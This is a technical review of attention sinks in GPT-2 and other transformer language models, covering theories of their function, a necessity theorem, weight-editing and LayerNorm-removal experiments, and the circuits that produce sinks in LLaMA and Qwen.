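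Barbero and colleagues' training experiments are more convincing. If sinks limit mixing, models trained on longer inputs should have more of them. They trained models of about 120 million parameters, roughly the size of GPT-2 small, on the same number of tokens but with different input lengths. The models trained on 128-token inputs had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer inputs had many more, although validation losses were similar.

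The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the share of heads giving the first token more than 0.8 of their attention rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. But Gu and colleagues compared several model families, including GPT-2, and found clearer sinks in larger models only in Pythia. The prediction about size therefore has weaker support than the one about input length.

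The over-mixing and off-switch accounts are largely compatible, since turning heads off is one way to reduce mixing, but only the off-switch account requires $v_1$ to be small. As Fesser and colleagues point out, adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so a sink with a large $v_1$ could also limit mixing.

The three accounts make different predictions for some fairly simple experiments:

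| Experiment | Off switch | Constant bias | Over-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set $v_1$ to zero and keep the attention weights | little effect | large effect | little effect |
| Hold each head's attention to position 1 at its average | large effect | little effect | little effect |
| Train on much shorter inputs | sinks remain | sinks remain | sinks weaken |

The second row is the most useful for GPT-2. It keeps the average amount of sink attention but prevents a head from adjusting the strength of its output.

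*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* combines parts of these accounts, arguing that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and those tokens. When the researchers suppressed the massive activations, deleting the sink's value vector brought the sink back. This suggests that massive activations are useful partly because they keep the sink's contribution small.

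### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks can't be solved by softmax attention without a sink. The task is a simplified version of a head that stays off until something triggers it. Each input has a BOS token, one trigger token at a random position $j$, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. Three coordinates mark which kind of token each one is, and at least two more hold random content, which is zero for the BOS token. The correct output is

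$$y_j=\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j}x_k,\qquad y_i=0\ \text{ for } i\ne j$$

At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the BOS token, and at every other position it must output zero. The loss is the largest error across all positions and all possible inputs. The content must come from a continuous distribution with bounded density.

The theorem covers a single softmax attention layer with one head. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is a loss $\eta>0$ such that every model with a loss of at most $\eta$ has, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

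$$\alpha_{i\to1}\ge1-\epsilon\quad\text{for every } i\ne j$$

In other words, a model that solves the task almost perfectly must put almost all of its attention on the BOS token whenever it isn't at the trigger. The proof assumes that a nearly perfect model doesn't do this and derives a contradiction:

1. The BOS token attends only to itself and must output zero, so its value is nearly zero.
2. If the model lacks a sink, then at some positions it gives a fixed share $\gamma$ of its attention to an ordinary token. The output there must still be zero, so that token's value can't be much longer than $\eta/\gamma$. The proof uses shorter inputs to rule out the possibility that other tokens cancel it.
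3. This happens for a range of ordinary tokens. Two of them, $z$ and $z'$, must differ noticeably in one content coordinate even though both have values close to zero.
4. Put each one between the BOS token and the same trigger token. The correct averages differ by $(z-z')/2$. But in both cases, the model's output is almost entirely a multiple of the trigger's value, so the two outputs can differ only along that one direction. With at least two content coordinates, the proof can choose $z$ and $z'$ to differ in another direction, and the model must get at least one of the averages wrong.

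The model needs to be able to attend to a token that contributes nothing. Only the BOS token can fill this role, because making an ordinary token contribute nothing would remove information the model needs at the trigger.

The problem disappears if the attention weights don't have to sum to one. Ran-Milo replaces softmax with a ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, and divides by the number of tokens so far, not counting the BOS token. If the trigger gives every token except BOS a score of 1, and all other scores are 0, the model computes the average exactly at the trigger and outputs zero at other positions, without ever attending to BOS. Trained models behaved the same way. On 16-token inputs, at positions other than the trigger, softmax models put nearly all their attention on BOS and ReLU models put almost none there.

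For a model with several layers, the theorem guarantees only a strong sink at one position in at least one layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head gave the BOS token almost no attention, although other heads had clear sinks.

The theorem doesn't prove that language modelling requires sinks. Its models consist of attention alone, whereas GPT-2 has MLPs that could cancel a head's unwanted output. Training on natural text also penalises only errors in the final prediction, so it never requires a particular head to output exactly zero. The theorem is relevant to real models because some of their heads seem to do similar work. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the BOS token, which has the shortest value vector. GPT-2's induction heads fit the pattern too. But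 we can't determine from the theorem how many of GPT-2's 144 heads need an off state, or how much of their sink attention is necessary.

### The case that sinks are a by-product

Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that sinks are computationally necessary, because models develop them even without the components that GPT-2 uses. But sinks could also be common because training tends to produce them. Gu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. When they raised the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 0.5, the sink rate rose from 18% to 41% and the validation loss worsened from 3.73 to 3.80. The extra sinks evidently didn't offset the harm from the stronger penalty, so a sink's strength is a poor guide to how much the model benefits from it.

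They also trained models with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one. These models had almost no sinks and a slightly lower loss than the softmax models. Like the ReLU result, this suggests that a model may need an off state without needing a sink. An and colleagues report that training converged faster when they changed attention to remove the outliers, which suggests that using a token and huge activations as an off switch slows training.

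*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many heads with strong sinks are redundant, and asks whether they can be pruned. It distinguishes pruning these heads from removing the BOS token. A head that is almost always off may contribute little, even if the remaining heads still need the sink. Strong sink attention alone doesn't show that a head is redundant, though, because GPT-2's induction heads also attend mostly to the first token.

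## Removing the sink from a trained GPT-2

Researchers can try to remove the sink from a trained GPT-2 in five places without training a new model: the query bias, the key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447, the values of those coordinates in the residual stream, the position vector $p_1$, and LayerNorm. A successful removal lowers the attention to position 1 and keeps the model's predictions about as good as before. Both need to be measured on the same modified model, but most studies of GPT-2 measured only one.

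Ran-Milo and colleagues measured attention but not loss. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, zeroed the massive activations and measured how well the model still predicted text, but they didn't measure attention. Baroni and colleagues measured both attention and loss after replacing LayerNorm, though they replaced it to make the model easier to analyze, not to remove the sink.

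| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 | Prediction quality |
|---|---|---|
| Query bias set to zero | BOS-attention falls from 0.563 to 0.251 | no data |
| Three key columns cut | BOS-attention falls from 0.563 to 0.367 | no data |
| $p_1$ replaced by $p_2$ | BOS-attention falls from 0.563 to 0.017 | no data |
| Massive activations set to zero | no data | WikiText perplexity rises from 30.42 to 30.57 |
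| LayerNorm replaced and model fine-tuned (GPT-2 medium) | sink rate falls from 55.3% to 45.3% | loss is 0.025 higher than after ordinary fine-tuning |

The earlier experiment with random query biases in RoBERTa is a poor substitute for the missing number in the first row, since random values may do much more damage than zeros.

### Setting the massive activations to zero

Researchers were disabling outlier coordinates before anyone used the term "attention sink". *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few of them badly disrupts BERT, even though this changes less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters. GPT-2 also has such coordinates, but the effect of disabling them varied between models.

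Owen and colleagues ran a similar test on a wide range of newer models and on GPT-2 (presumably the small version, since the paper doesn't give the size). They ran each model normally up to the layer where massive activations first appear, overwrote the massive values in that layer's output, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They replaced the values with zero in one version of the test and with their average over 100 text samples in the other, using separate averages for the first position and for later ones.

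The table gives some of the WikiText perplexities, with a BOS token in front of the text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |

Removing the sink raises GPT-2's perplexity by 0.15 and its loss by only 0.005. In LLaMA-2-7B, the loss rises by about 7.5. GPT-2's perplexity changes are similarly small on two other text collections (37.61 to 37.71 and 53.72 to 53.85), and without a BOS token its WikiText perplexity goes from 30.22 to 30.21. So the earlier finding that LLaMA2-13B breaks without its massive activations doesn't hold for GPT-2.

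It isn't clear why some models break and others don't. Owen's group noticed that the damage tends to be worse in models whose massive activations appear suddenly, stay constant through the middle layers and then vanish suddenly. But they found exceptions and have no reliable way to predict which models will break.

Setting the activations to their mean is a much weaker test. Timkey and van Schijndel found that GPT-2's vectors at position 1 are almost the same for every token, so the mean is close to the original value. The test shows that the values hardly vary, but not whether the model needs them.

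### Whether the sink survives the zeroing

The perplexity of 30.57 may not show the effect of removing the sink, because Owen and colleagues didn't report attention after the zeroing. The attention maps in their paper come from models that they retrained. Perplexity may have risen only slightly because GPT-2 barely relies on its sink, or because the zeroing left the sink in place.

The key-column test left BOS-attention at 65% of its normal value, which supports the second explanation. If most of the sink remains when attention can't use the three outlier coordinates at all, zeroing them at one point in the residual stream may well leave a large sink too.

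However, the two changes affect LayerNorm differently, so the 65% is only a rough guide. Cutting the key columns leaves the huge values in place, which keeps the divisor $\sigma_1$ large and gives position 1 an almost empty key. Zeroing the values themselves shrinks the divisor. In the earlier example, with one coordinate at 3,000 and the rest around 1, it drops from about 108 to about 1, and the other coordinates return to full size. Position 1 then has a key of ordinary length, which could attract more or less attention than the almost empty one.

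The sink could also survive because of how a massive activation is defined. The test only zeroes coordinates above a threshold of 100, so it would zero one at 3,000 but not one at 90. If the other coordinates are around 1, LayerNorm turns 90 into 26.5 and 3,000 into 27.7, so the smaller value could attract nearly as much attention. One of GPT-2's three outlier coordinates could therefore fall below the threshold and still support a sink. The published results don't show how many of the three the test zeroed.

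Later layers might also restore the values. In the GPT-2 that Owen's group retrained, massive activations first appear in what they call layer 2. If the same is true of OpenAI's checkpoint, where they zeroed the values depends on how they number layers. If they count from 1, they zeroed the values before the third layer's MLP, where Dial found most of the growth in coordinate 447, and that MLP could have produced the large value anyway. If they count from 0, they zeroed the values just after this MLP, and a full recovery is less likely.

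Studies of other models differ on whether the sink disappears along with the massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on LLaMA-3.2-1B that changes one coordinate of the first token's vector just before the MLP that creates the massive activations. Changing this coordinate from its normal value of 8.81 to a sufficiently negative one removes the massive activations, but the first token still gets about 46% of the attention in the next layer, compared with 89% normally. The 46% is an average that includes early positions, which may account for part of it.

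Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, by contrast, got a sink rate of zero in LLaMA3-8B by removing the MLP output that creates the massive activations. The two results don't contradict each other, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used a different model and counted heads instead of averaging attention. Together, the results show that the sink has to be measured separately in each case.

Results from training runs also suggest caution. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that in Llama-style models, the size of the massive activations varies largely independently of both perplexity and the share of heads with a sink. But when the learning rate was raised from 0.000075 to 0.0003, the largest activation grew from 1,447 to 3,818 and the share of sink heads from 18.6% to 46.0%, while perplexity improved from 11.8 to 10.1.

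For GPT-2, the more likely explanation seems to be that the sink survived. The later layers were trained with more than half of their attention going to position 1. If that attention moved to other tokens, we would expect the loss to rise by more than 0.005, unless the heads involved contribute almost nothing. This is a guess until someone repeats the test and records the attention.

### Changing the position vector

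Replacing $p_1$ with $p_2$ is the most promising edit because it changes only one vector and removes the sink almost completely. Its effect on prediction quality is unknown.

*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence. It tested GPT-2 and other models on sentences whose position numbers had all been shifted by the same amount, so that a sentence might start at position 101 instead of 1. The sentences came from BLiMP, a set of pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. A model is right when it assigns the lower perplexity to the grammatical sentence.

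GPT-2 did much worse on shifted sentences, and more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift. Removing $p_1$ may have caused this, but the shift changes every token's position vector, including many that have nothing to do with the sink. GPT-2 could instead be doing worse because it rarely receives a short text that starts at position 101.

The sink may not have disappeared in this experiment. Sinha and colleagues put special tokens in front of each sentence, and in models like RoBERTa they kept the first one at position 1 while shifting everything else, because this improved the results considerably. GPT-2's inputs started with an end-of-text token in the same place. If that token also stayed at position 1, it kept $p_1$ and probably remained a sink, in which case the drop in accuracy must have another cause.

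A more direct test would replace $p_1$ alone and compute the loss on ordinary text. Reporting the loss by position would help, because the first few predictions might get worse simply from having a wrong position vector nearby. A loss that is still higher hundreds of tokens later would be better evidence that the model depends on the sink.

### Taking out LayerNorm

LayerNorm makes a model harder to analyze because dividing by $\sigma$ makes each component's effect depend on everything else in the residual stream. Researchers have therefore tried to remove it from GPT-2. The same division also scales the first position's huge vector down to a normal length, so if a constant replaces $\sigma$, the model has to handle that vector in some other way.

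*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) found that replacing $\sigma$ with a constant in every LayerNorm at once broke GPT-2 small beyond repair. The loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, compared with about 3.1 for the original model. The model recovered when Heimersheim replaced $\sigma$ in one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned in between. He used a separate, larger constant for the first position and removed this exception at the end.

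The first position needed its own constant because its vector is close to ten times as long as the others in GPT-2 medium. A constant that suits the other positions would make both the first position's normalised vector and the part of its key that depends on it nearly ten times too long. The model adapts during fine-tuning by making the first position's vector smaller.

#### The procedure and its cost

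Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. In the notation used earlier, they replaced each LayerNorm with

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(r)_d=g_d\,\frac{r_d-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+c_d$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over the tokens in a batch, fixed at the moment of replacement. For GPT-2 small, they began with 20 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They then replaced the LayerNorms before the MLPs one by one, followed by those that feed the queries and keys, those that feed the values, and finally the one before the output. The last replacement came at step 104, and fine-tuning continued to step 300, or about 157 million tokens in total.

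They also added a term to the training loss that discourages differences in size between positions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E_i\!\left[(\sigma_i-\hat\sigma)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over all positions except the first and any end-of-text tokens. The expectation includes every position, so the term penalises an oversized vector at the first position. They applied the penalty only to the vectors that enter the final LayerNorm.

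The table gives the losses on held-out text from OpenWebText, the fine-tuning dataset. The ordinary fine-tuning runs had the same number of steps but kept LayerNorm and left out the extra loss term.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Without LayerNorm | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 0.025 |
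| GPT-2 large | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 0.025 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on this kind of text lowers GPT-2 small's loss by 0.088, and removing LayerNorm reverses about three quarters of that gain. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. The model without LayerNorm still has a lower loss than the original, so the ordinary fine-tuning runs are needed to show that removing LayerNorm raises the loss.

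Whether a loss increase of 0.067 is small depends on the model's purpose. Heimersheim roughly estimates that a loss difference of 0.05 corresponds to having 93 million parameters instead of 117 million with the same compute. That may be acceptable in a model built for research, but he doesn't expect anyone to accept it in a product.

Average loss also hides some side effects. The models without LayerNorm are overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 on a second dataset, The Pile, although its median loss was close to the original's. Nearly all of the increase came from three texts with characters or character combinations that were missing from the fine-tuning data.

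#### What happened to the sink

Fine-tuning without LayerNorm shrank GPT-2 medium's first vector to roughly a tenth of its former length, but the sink rate fell by only ten percentage points. Baroni and colleagues saw the vector shrink even in runs without the extra loss term, so that term alone doesn't explain the shrinkage.

The 95% confidence intervals for the sink rate (53.1% to 58.1% before, 42.0% to 48.5% after) don't overlap, so the drop is probably more than sampling noise. But the paper gives no sink rate for the model with ordinary fine-tuning, and some of the drop could come from fine-tuning itself. In Dial's experiment, further training alone shrank GPT-2 small's largest activation. The sink rate also only counts heads above a threshold, so the average attention to position 1 could have fallen by more or by less.

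Removing LayerNorm thus eliminates the oversized vector with a fairly small increase in loss, and may help with the practical problems that huge values cause, but it mostly fails to remove the sink. It also changes every normalisation step in the model, so the 0.025 increase in GPT-2 medium's loss doesn't measure the effect of the ten-point drop in the sink rate.

A newer method removes LayerNorm from GPT-2 small with a smaller increase in loss. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, gradually blend each LayerNorm into a fixed linear map. Their GPT-2 small reaches a loss of 3.0685 without any LayerNorm and 3.0584 with only the final one. They didn't measure the sink, and they leave open how well their models handle outlier activations.

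### Measuring the sink and the loss together

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) shows how informative it can be to measure attention and output together. The study removed sinks from image patches by editing their keys along one direction, and reported the changes in both measures for ten models that process images and text. In four of the models, the freed attention went to a sink in the text, whose share of attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21. The part of the image that mattered for the question got no more attention than before. In Gemma-4, the edit changed the output noticeably without clearing the attention map, so the researchers decided not to use it there.

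Either measurement alone would have been misleading. The attention maps of the first four models changed sharply, which might suggest that they now attended more to the image. GPT-2 has no second sink to replace the first, so the freed attention could spread over real tokens or concentrate on a new position. It is therefore important to record attention to every position.

#### Before fine-tuning

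The first stage is to apply each edit to the original GPT-2 and measure attention and loss in the same run, on held-out text of a fixed length. This stage should also compare the loss on new and repeated passages. Induction heads send most of their attention to the sink when they have nothing to copy, so removing the sink might make them interfere with predictions on new text but hardly affect predictions on repeated text.

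Partial edits are also worth testing. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that partly relaxing the first token's rigid representation improves performance. It suggests that sinks carry useful signals but become harmful when that representation is too rigid. If this applies to GPT-2, the best model might have a sink that is weakened but not minimized.

Each edit needs a control that disturbs the model about as much but leaves the sink in place. The following controls would be stricter than cutting random key columns.

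| Edit | Matched control |
|---|---|
| Set the query bias to zero | Keep the bias and add a random vector of the same length to every query |
| Replace $p_1$ with $p_2$ | Keep $p_1$ and add a random vector as long as $p_2-p_1$ |
| Zero the three coordinates at position 1 | Zero the same coordinates at all other positions |
| Cut the three key columns | Cut three other columns that change the keys by a similar amount |

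Several random vectors are needed, because any one of them might happen to weaken the sink. Only those that leave the sink close to full strength can serve as controls. If an edit raises the loss much more than its control does, losing the sink is a plausible reason. If both raise the loss equally, the damage probably comes from the size of the disturbance.

#### After fine-tuning

A rise in loss right after an edit doesn't prove that GPT-2 needs a sink, because the later layers were trained with one. The second stage therefore continues training each edited model for a few hundred steps, alongside an unedited model that gets the same data and learning rate. One run should hold the edit fixed, for example by keeping the query bias at zero, and another should let training change the edited weights.

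Holding the edit fixed during training tests whether GPT-2 can learn to form a sink in another way. Ran-Milo and colleagues expect that training can often produce one.

| | Loss matches the unedited model | Loss stays higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Sink stays away** | GPT-2 can do without it | The sink was useful, or the edit removed something else that was |
| **Sink returns** | Training favours a sink, but its usefulness remains open | The edit did damage that a new sink can't repair |

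A returning sink is the hardest result to interpret because a sink can grow during training without improving the model, as in the weight-decay experiment. Another run could penalise any position that draws a large share of attention across many heads and inputs, so that the sink can't return at position 1 or anywhere else. If the loss recovers anyway, GPT-2 doesn't need the sink. If the loss levels off above the unedited model's, the gap is an upper limit on how much the sink lowers the loss, because the penalty may also block useful attention.

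Fine-tuning GPT-2 small for 300 steps took Baroni and colleagues between 1 and 1.5 GPU-hours, so running all four edits in three versions each would take less than a day on one GPU. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would multiply that time, but the project would still be small.

No published study appears to have combined these tests on GPT-2. Baroni's group came closest but did not measure the sink rate in a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm. They have released the fine-tuned models with and without LayerNorm in all four sizes, so anyone can measure the sink rates without further training. If fine-tuning alone lowers GPT-2 medium's sink rate to about 45%, removing LayerNorm had no effect on the sink.

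## Whether the same circuit exists in other models

Most newer language models have neither query biases nor learned position vectors, yet their sinks are as strong as GPT-2's or stronger. By Gu and colleagues' measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink. GPT-2's circuit therefore can't be the only way to make a sink, and some edits that work on GPT-2 can't be made in other models because they lack the components being edited.

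### Is each part dispensable?

Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that no single part of GPT-2's circuit is necessary for sinks, because sinks also appear in models without query biases, models without MLPs and models without position encodings. They conclude that training reliably builds a sink from whatever components are available, so leaving one out before training may not prevent sinks. Their three examples vary considerably in how well they support this argument.

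LLaMA-type models have no query biases, and their normalisation step, RMSNorm, rescales a vector without adding an offset. So nothing adds a constant to every query, and any tendency the queries share must come from what the tokens' vectors have in common.

GPT-2 retrained without $b_Q$ would be an easier case than LLaMA, because LayerNorm's offset could still supply the same constant. A fair test would have to remove both $b_Q$ and the offset.

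The example of MLPs is weak evidence. Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, trained a small model made only of attention layers on a simple regression task. Early in training, the entropy of each position's attention weights fell to zero, which means all the weight went to one position. This happened as the gradients exploded and the loss spiked.

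Low entropy doesn't imply a sink. If every position attends only to itself, the entropy is zero, but no position draws attention from the others. Hong and Lee also drew random scores for 200 positions, where the maximum entropy is about 5.3. The entropy was 4.9 when the scores had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.012 when they had a standard deviation of 8, even though no position was favored in advance. Hong and Lee note that sink measures and entropy aggregate attention differently. Their formulas also let positions attend to later ones, so the first position has no special status.

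Ran-Milo's theorem about the trigger task supports the claim better because it covers a single attention layer with no MLP. But the inputs in that task mark the BOS token with its own coordinate, so the model doesn't need to compute which token comes first. It is still an open question whether a language model without MLPs would form a sink on ordinary text.

#### Removing the position encoding

The evidence on position encodings comes from retraining models. Gu and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models, with about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings, on five billion tokens each, changing only how the models represent position.

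| Position encoding | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Fixed vector added to each token | 32.7% | 3.74 |
| Learned vector added to each token, as in GPT-2 | 33.1% | 3.79 |
| Relative (a term for distance added to each score) | 35.5% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi (a penalty on each score that grows with distance) | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| Rotary (queries and keys rotated according to position) | 18.2% | 3.73 |

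The model without any positional encoding has about as many sinks as the ones with ALiBi and rotary encoding, so a sink doesn't require positional encoding. The models that add position vectors have more sinks, but the differences may be noise. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same one-billion-parameter model at three similar learning rates and got sink rates of 54%, 68% and 33%.

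A GPT-2 model trained without position vectors also formed a sink, though a weaker one. The position vector therefore seems to be the part of the circuit that GPT-2 is most likely to replace, though perhaps only partly.

#### What the argument leaves out

All three examples have the remaining part of GPT-2's circuit, the structure of the key matrices that turns the huge coordinates into a high-scoring key. Newer models have something very similar, so this part may be common to many sinks.

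Sinks in LLaMA show that other circuits exist, but LLaMA also differs from GPT-2 in its normalisation, MLPs, data and length of training, so they don't show that GPT-2 would build one of those circuits if it were retrained without one part. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite no retraining of GPT-2 without query biases or without MLPs.

Such an experiment would need a long training run, because a short one could easily miss a sink that was still forming. When Peng and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model without a BOS token, its sink rate was 10% after 20 billion tokens and 80% after 100 billion.

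### A sink that starts from the causal mask

A model without position vectors can still recognise the first token, because the causal mask lets that token attend only to itself. Peng and colleagues traced how this leads to a sink in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and they call the mechanism the P0-Sink Circuit (P0 is position zero, the first position).

1. In the first layer, attention at position 1 passes on that token's own value vectors unmixed. At later positions it passes on averages.
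2. The MLPs of the first two layers turn this difference into a very long vector at position 1.
3. By the end of the second layer, that vector points in almost the same direction whatever the first token is.
4. Heads in later layers give this direction a high score.

They explain the first step with a simple model in which every value vector has a shared part $u$ and a part $z_j$ specific to its token:

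$$v_j=\beta u+\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z_j$$

All the $z_j$ have length 1 and point in random directions at right angles to $u$. The expected squared length of the attention output at position $i$ is then

$$\mathbb E\,\|o_i\|^2=\beta^2+(1-\beta^2)\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i\to j}^2$$

The sum of the squared attention weights is 1 at position 1 and 0.1 when attention is spread evenly over ten positions. With $\beta^2=0.3$, the expected squared length drops from 1 to 0.37, because averaging keeps the part the vectors share and cancels much of the rest.

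The measured lengths follow this pattern, but the first position doesn't stand out much. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first layer's attention output has an average length of 0.87 at position 1, 0.82 at position 2 and 0.59 at position 65. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average is 1.04 at position 1 and 1.03 at position 2, so length alone would be a poor way to tell the two positions apart.

The fourth step is the least developed. Peng and colleagues don't trace which part of the queries favours the new direction, but they explain why it makes a good target during training. If an update changes a vector by a small amount $\delta$, the normalised vector changes by about $\delta_\perp/\rho$, where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ at right angles to the vector and $\rho$ is the vector's root-mean-square size. A vector that is 100 times as long turns only a hundredth as far under the same update, so heads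 can adapt to a direction that barely moves. GPT-2's query biases could have adapted to its three outlier coordinates in the same way.

#### Repeated tokens and missing BOS tokens

Repeating one token shows which models depend on the mask. In a model without position vectors, all the value vectors are then identical, so averaging them gives every position the vector that normally belongs to position 1, and the attention spreads out. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate at position 1 fell to zero in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B. In GPT-2 XL it was still 62%, compared with 77% on natural text, as we would expect if $p_1$ still marks the first position.

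Some models seem to recognise a particular token instead. When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from LLaMA-3.1-8B's input, the sink rate from the third layer onwards stayed at 95%. In Mistral-7B, the sink rate over all layers fell from 87% to 2%, and the loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. They attribute the lower sink rate to sliding-window attention, in which later tokens lose access to the first one. This explanation is uncertain because Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 75% in Mistral-7B on random tokens, apparently without a BOS token. The two groups may have used different versions of the model.

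Training can also make a sink form at a token other than the first. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, and the sink formed there.

### Making a sink at position 11

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, give a similar account of LLaMA-2-7B and test it by creating sinks in new places. They changed the attention mask so that the token at position 11 could attend only to itself, and left the mask unchanged for the other tokens. Position 11 became a sink, and the same happened in LLaMA-3-8B.

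They then left the mask alone and pushed the attention output at position 11 away from its average $\mu$:

$$o'=\mu+\lambda\,(o-\mu)$$

Raising $\lambda$ also created a sink, but multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ did not. The second result counts against Peng and colleagues' description of the signal, in which the MLPs respond to the length of the attention output. Both sets of results make sense if the signal is the size of the token-specific part relative to the shared part. In the simple model above, this ratio is $\sqrt{1-\beta^2}/\beta$ at position 1, and an even average over $n$ positions divides it by $\sqrt n$. Raising $\lambda$ in the formula increases the ratio, while scaling the whole output leaves it unchanged.

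Li and colleagues call the difference between positions a variance discrepancy, because the attention output varies more from input to input at position 1 than elsewhere. They follow it through the second and third layers:

1. The second layer's output matrix preserves the difference. It tends to give larger weights to the dimensions in which position 1 varies most.
2. Hidden unit 7890 in that layer's MLP, which they call a super neuron because its input weights are unusually large, responds strongly at position 1 and very little elsewhere.
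3. Most of this unit's output weights are close to zero, but a few are large, so its activity goes into a few coordinates, such as 2533.
4. After the third layer's normalisation, coordinate 2533 at position 1 is about 260 times the average size. The first position's key is then almost exactly a multiple of one row of the key matrix.
5. In many heads, this key lines up with the main direction of the query matrix, and nearly every token's query has a positive dot product with it.

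The last four steps closely match what Dial found for coordinate 447 in GPT-2 small. The two models differ mainly at the start of the process, because GPT-2's sink depends on $p_1$.

The account has a gap at the second step. The token-specific part points in a different direction for each token, while a hidden unit has fixed input weights. Peng and colleagues similarly object that the account doesn't explain how the model uses the mask's asymmetry.

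### One layer that creates the huge values

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* focuses on the amplifier. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's activations grow several hundredfold in layer 7. The paper finds an amplifying layer in every model it examines, ranging from layer 2 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B to layer 7 in the Qwen3 models.

Within that layer, the normalisation before the MLP has especially large gains in the coordinates where the first token's vector is already concentrated, and the MLP then enlarges the result. When the researchers removed the MLP, elevated values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in later ones. When they removed the normalisation, the large values remained, but they were much smaller. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* narrows the cause further to a single coordinate of the MLP's input.

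This account doesn't explain why the first token is different to begin with. Its vector already stands out before the MLP acts, and a sink is visible in the same layer's attention, which runs before the MLP. The layer is also uncertain for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The paper puts it at 6 for the base model and 7 for the instruction-tuned version, while Peng and colleagues find the long vector after two layers. They may be using different criteria, but anyone who wants to edit a single layer needs to know which layer is right.

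#### Weakening the sink in Qwen3-4B

The paper also proposes an edit called WeMask, which zeroes some coordinates of the first token's vector just before attention, from the amplifying layer onwards. These are the coordinates with the largest normalisation gains, rather than the largest activations. Attention maps show that the sink is weaker after the edit but still present.

The table gives the average score over five question-answering benchmarks. In one version the researchers applied the mask after fine-tuning the model, and in the other they kept it on during fine-tuning.

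| Share of coordinates masked | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask on during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

The gains are at most half a point, and they don't carry over reliably. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the mask after fine-tuning slightly lowered all five reported scores.

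The researchers infer from the last row that removing a sink completely does harm. But masking every coordinate also erases whatever else the first token's vector contributes to attention. Keeping the mask on during fine-tuning avoids more than 90% of the damage, so most of it seems to come from changing the vector after the model has been trained to use it. The remaining two points could come from losing the sink or from losing the first token's content.

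The effect of masking depends heavily on which coordinates are masked. On PIQA, a benchmark with two possible answers per question, the fine-tuned model scored 80.3% without a mask and 81.0% with WeMask. Masking random coordinates lowered the score to 56.0%, and masking the largest activations lowered it to 49.2%, no better than guessing.

### How the circuits compare

| | GPT-2 small | LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
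|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What marks the first position** | its position vector $p_1$ | attending only to itself | attending only to itself | not explained |
| **What amplifies it** | MLPs of layers 1 and 3 | MLPs of layers 1 and 2 | MLP of layer 2, especially unit 7890 | normalisation and MLP of the layer labelled 7 |
| **Why queries prefer it** | query bias, and probably a shared part of the content | not traced in detail | its key lines up with the main direction of many query matrices | its key is nearly constant, but the query side is not traced |
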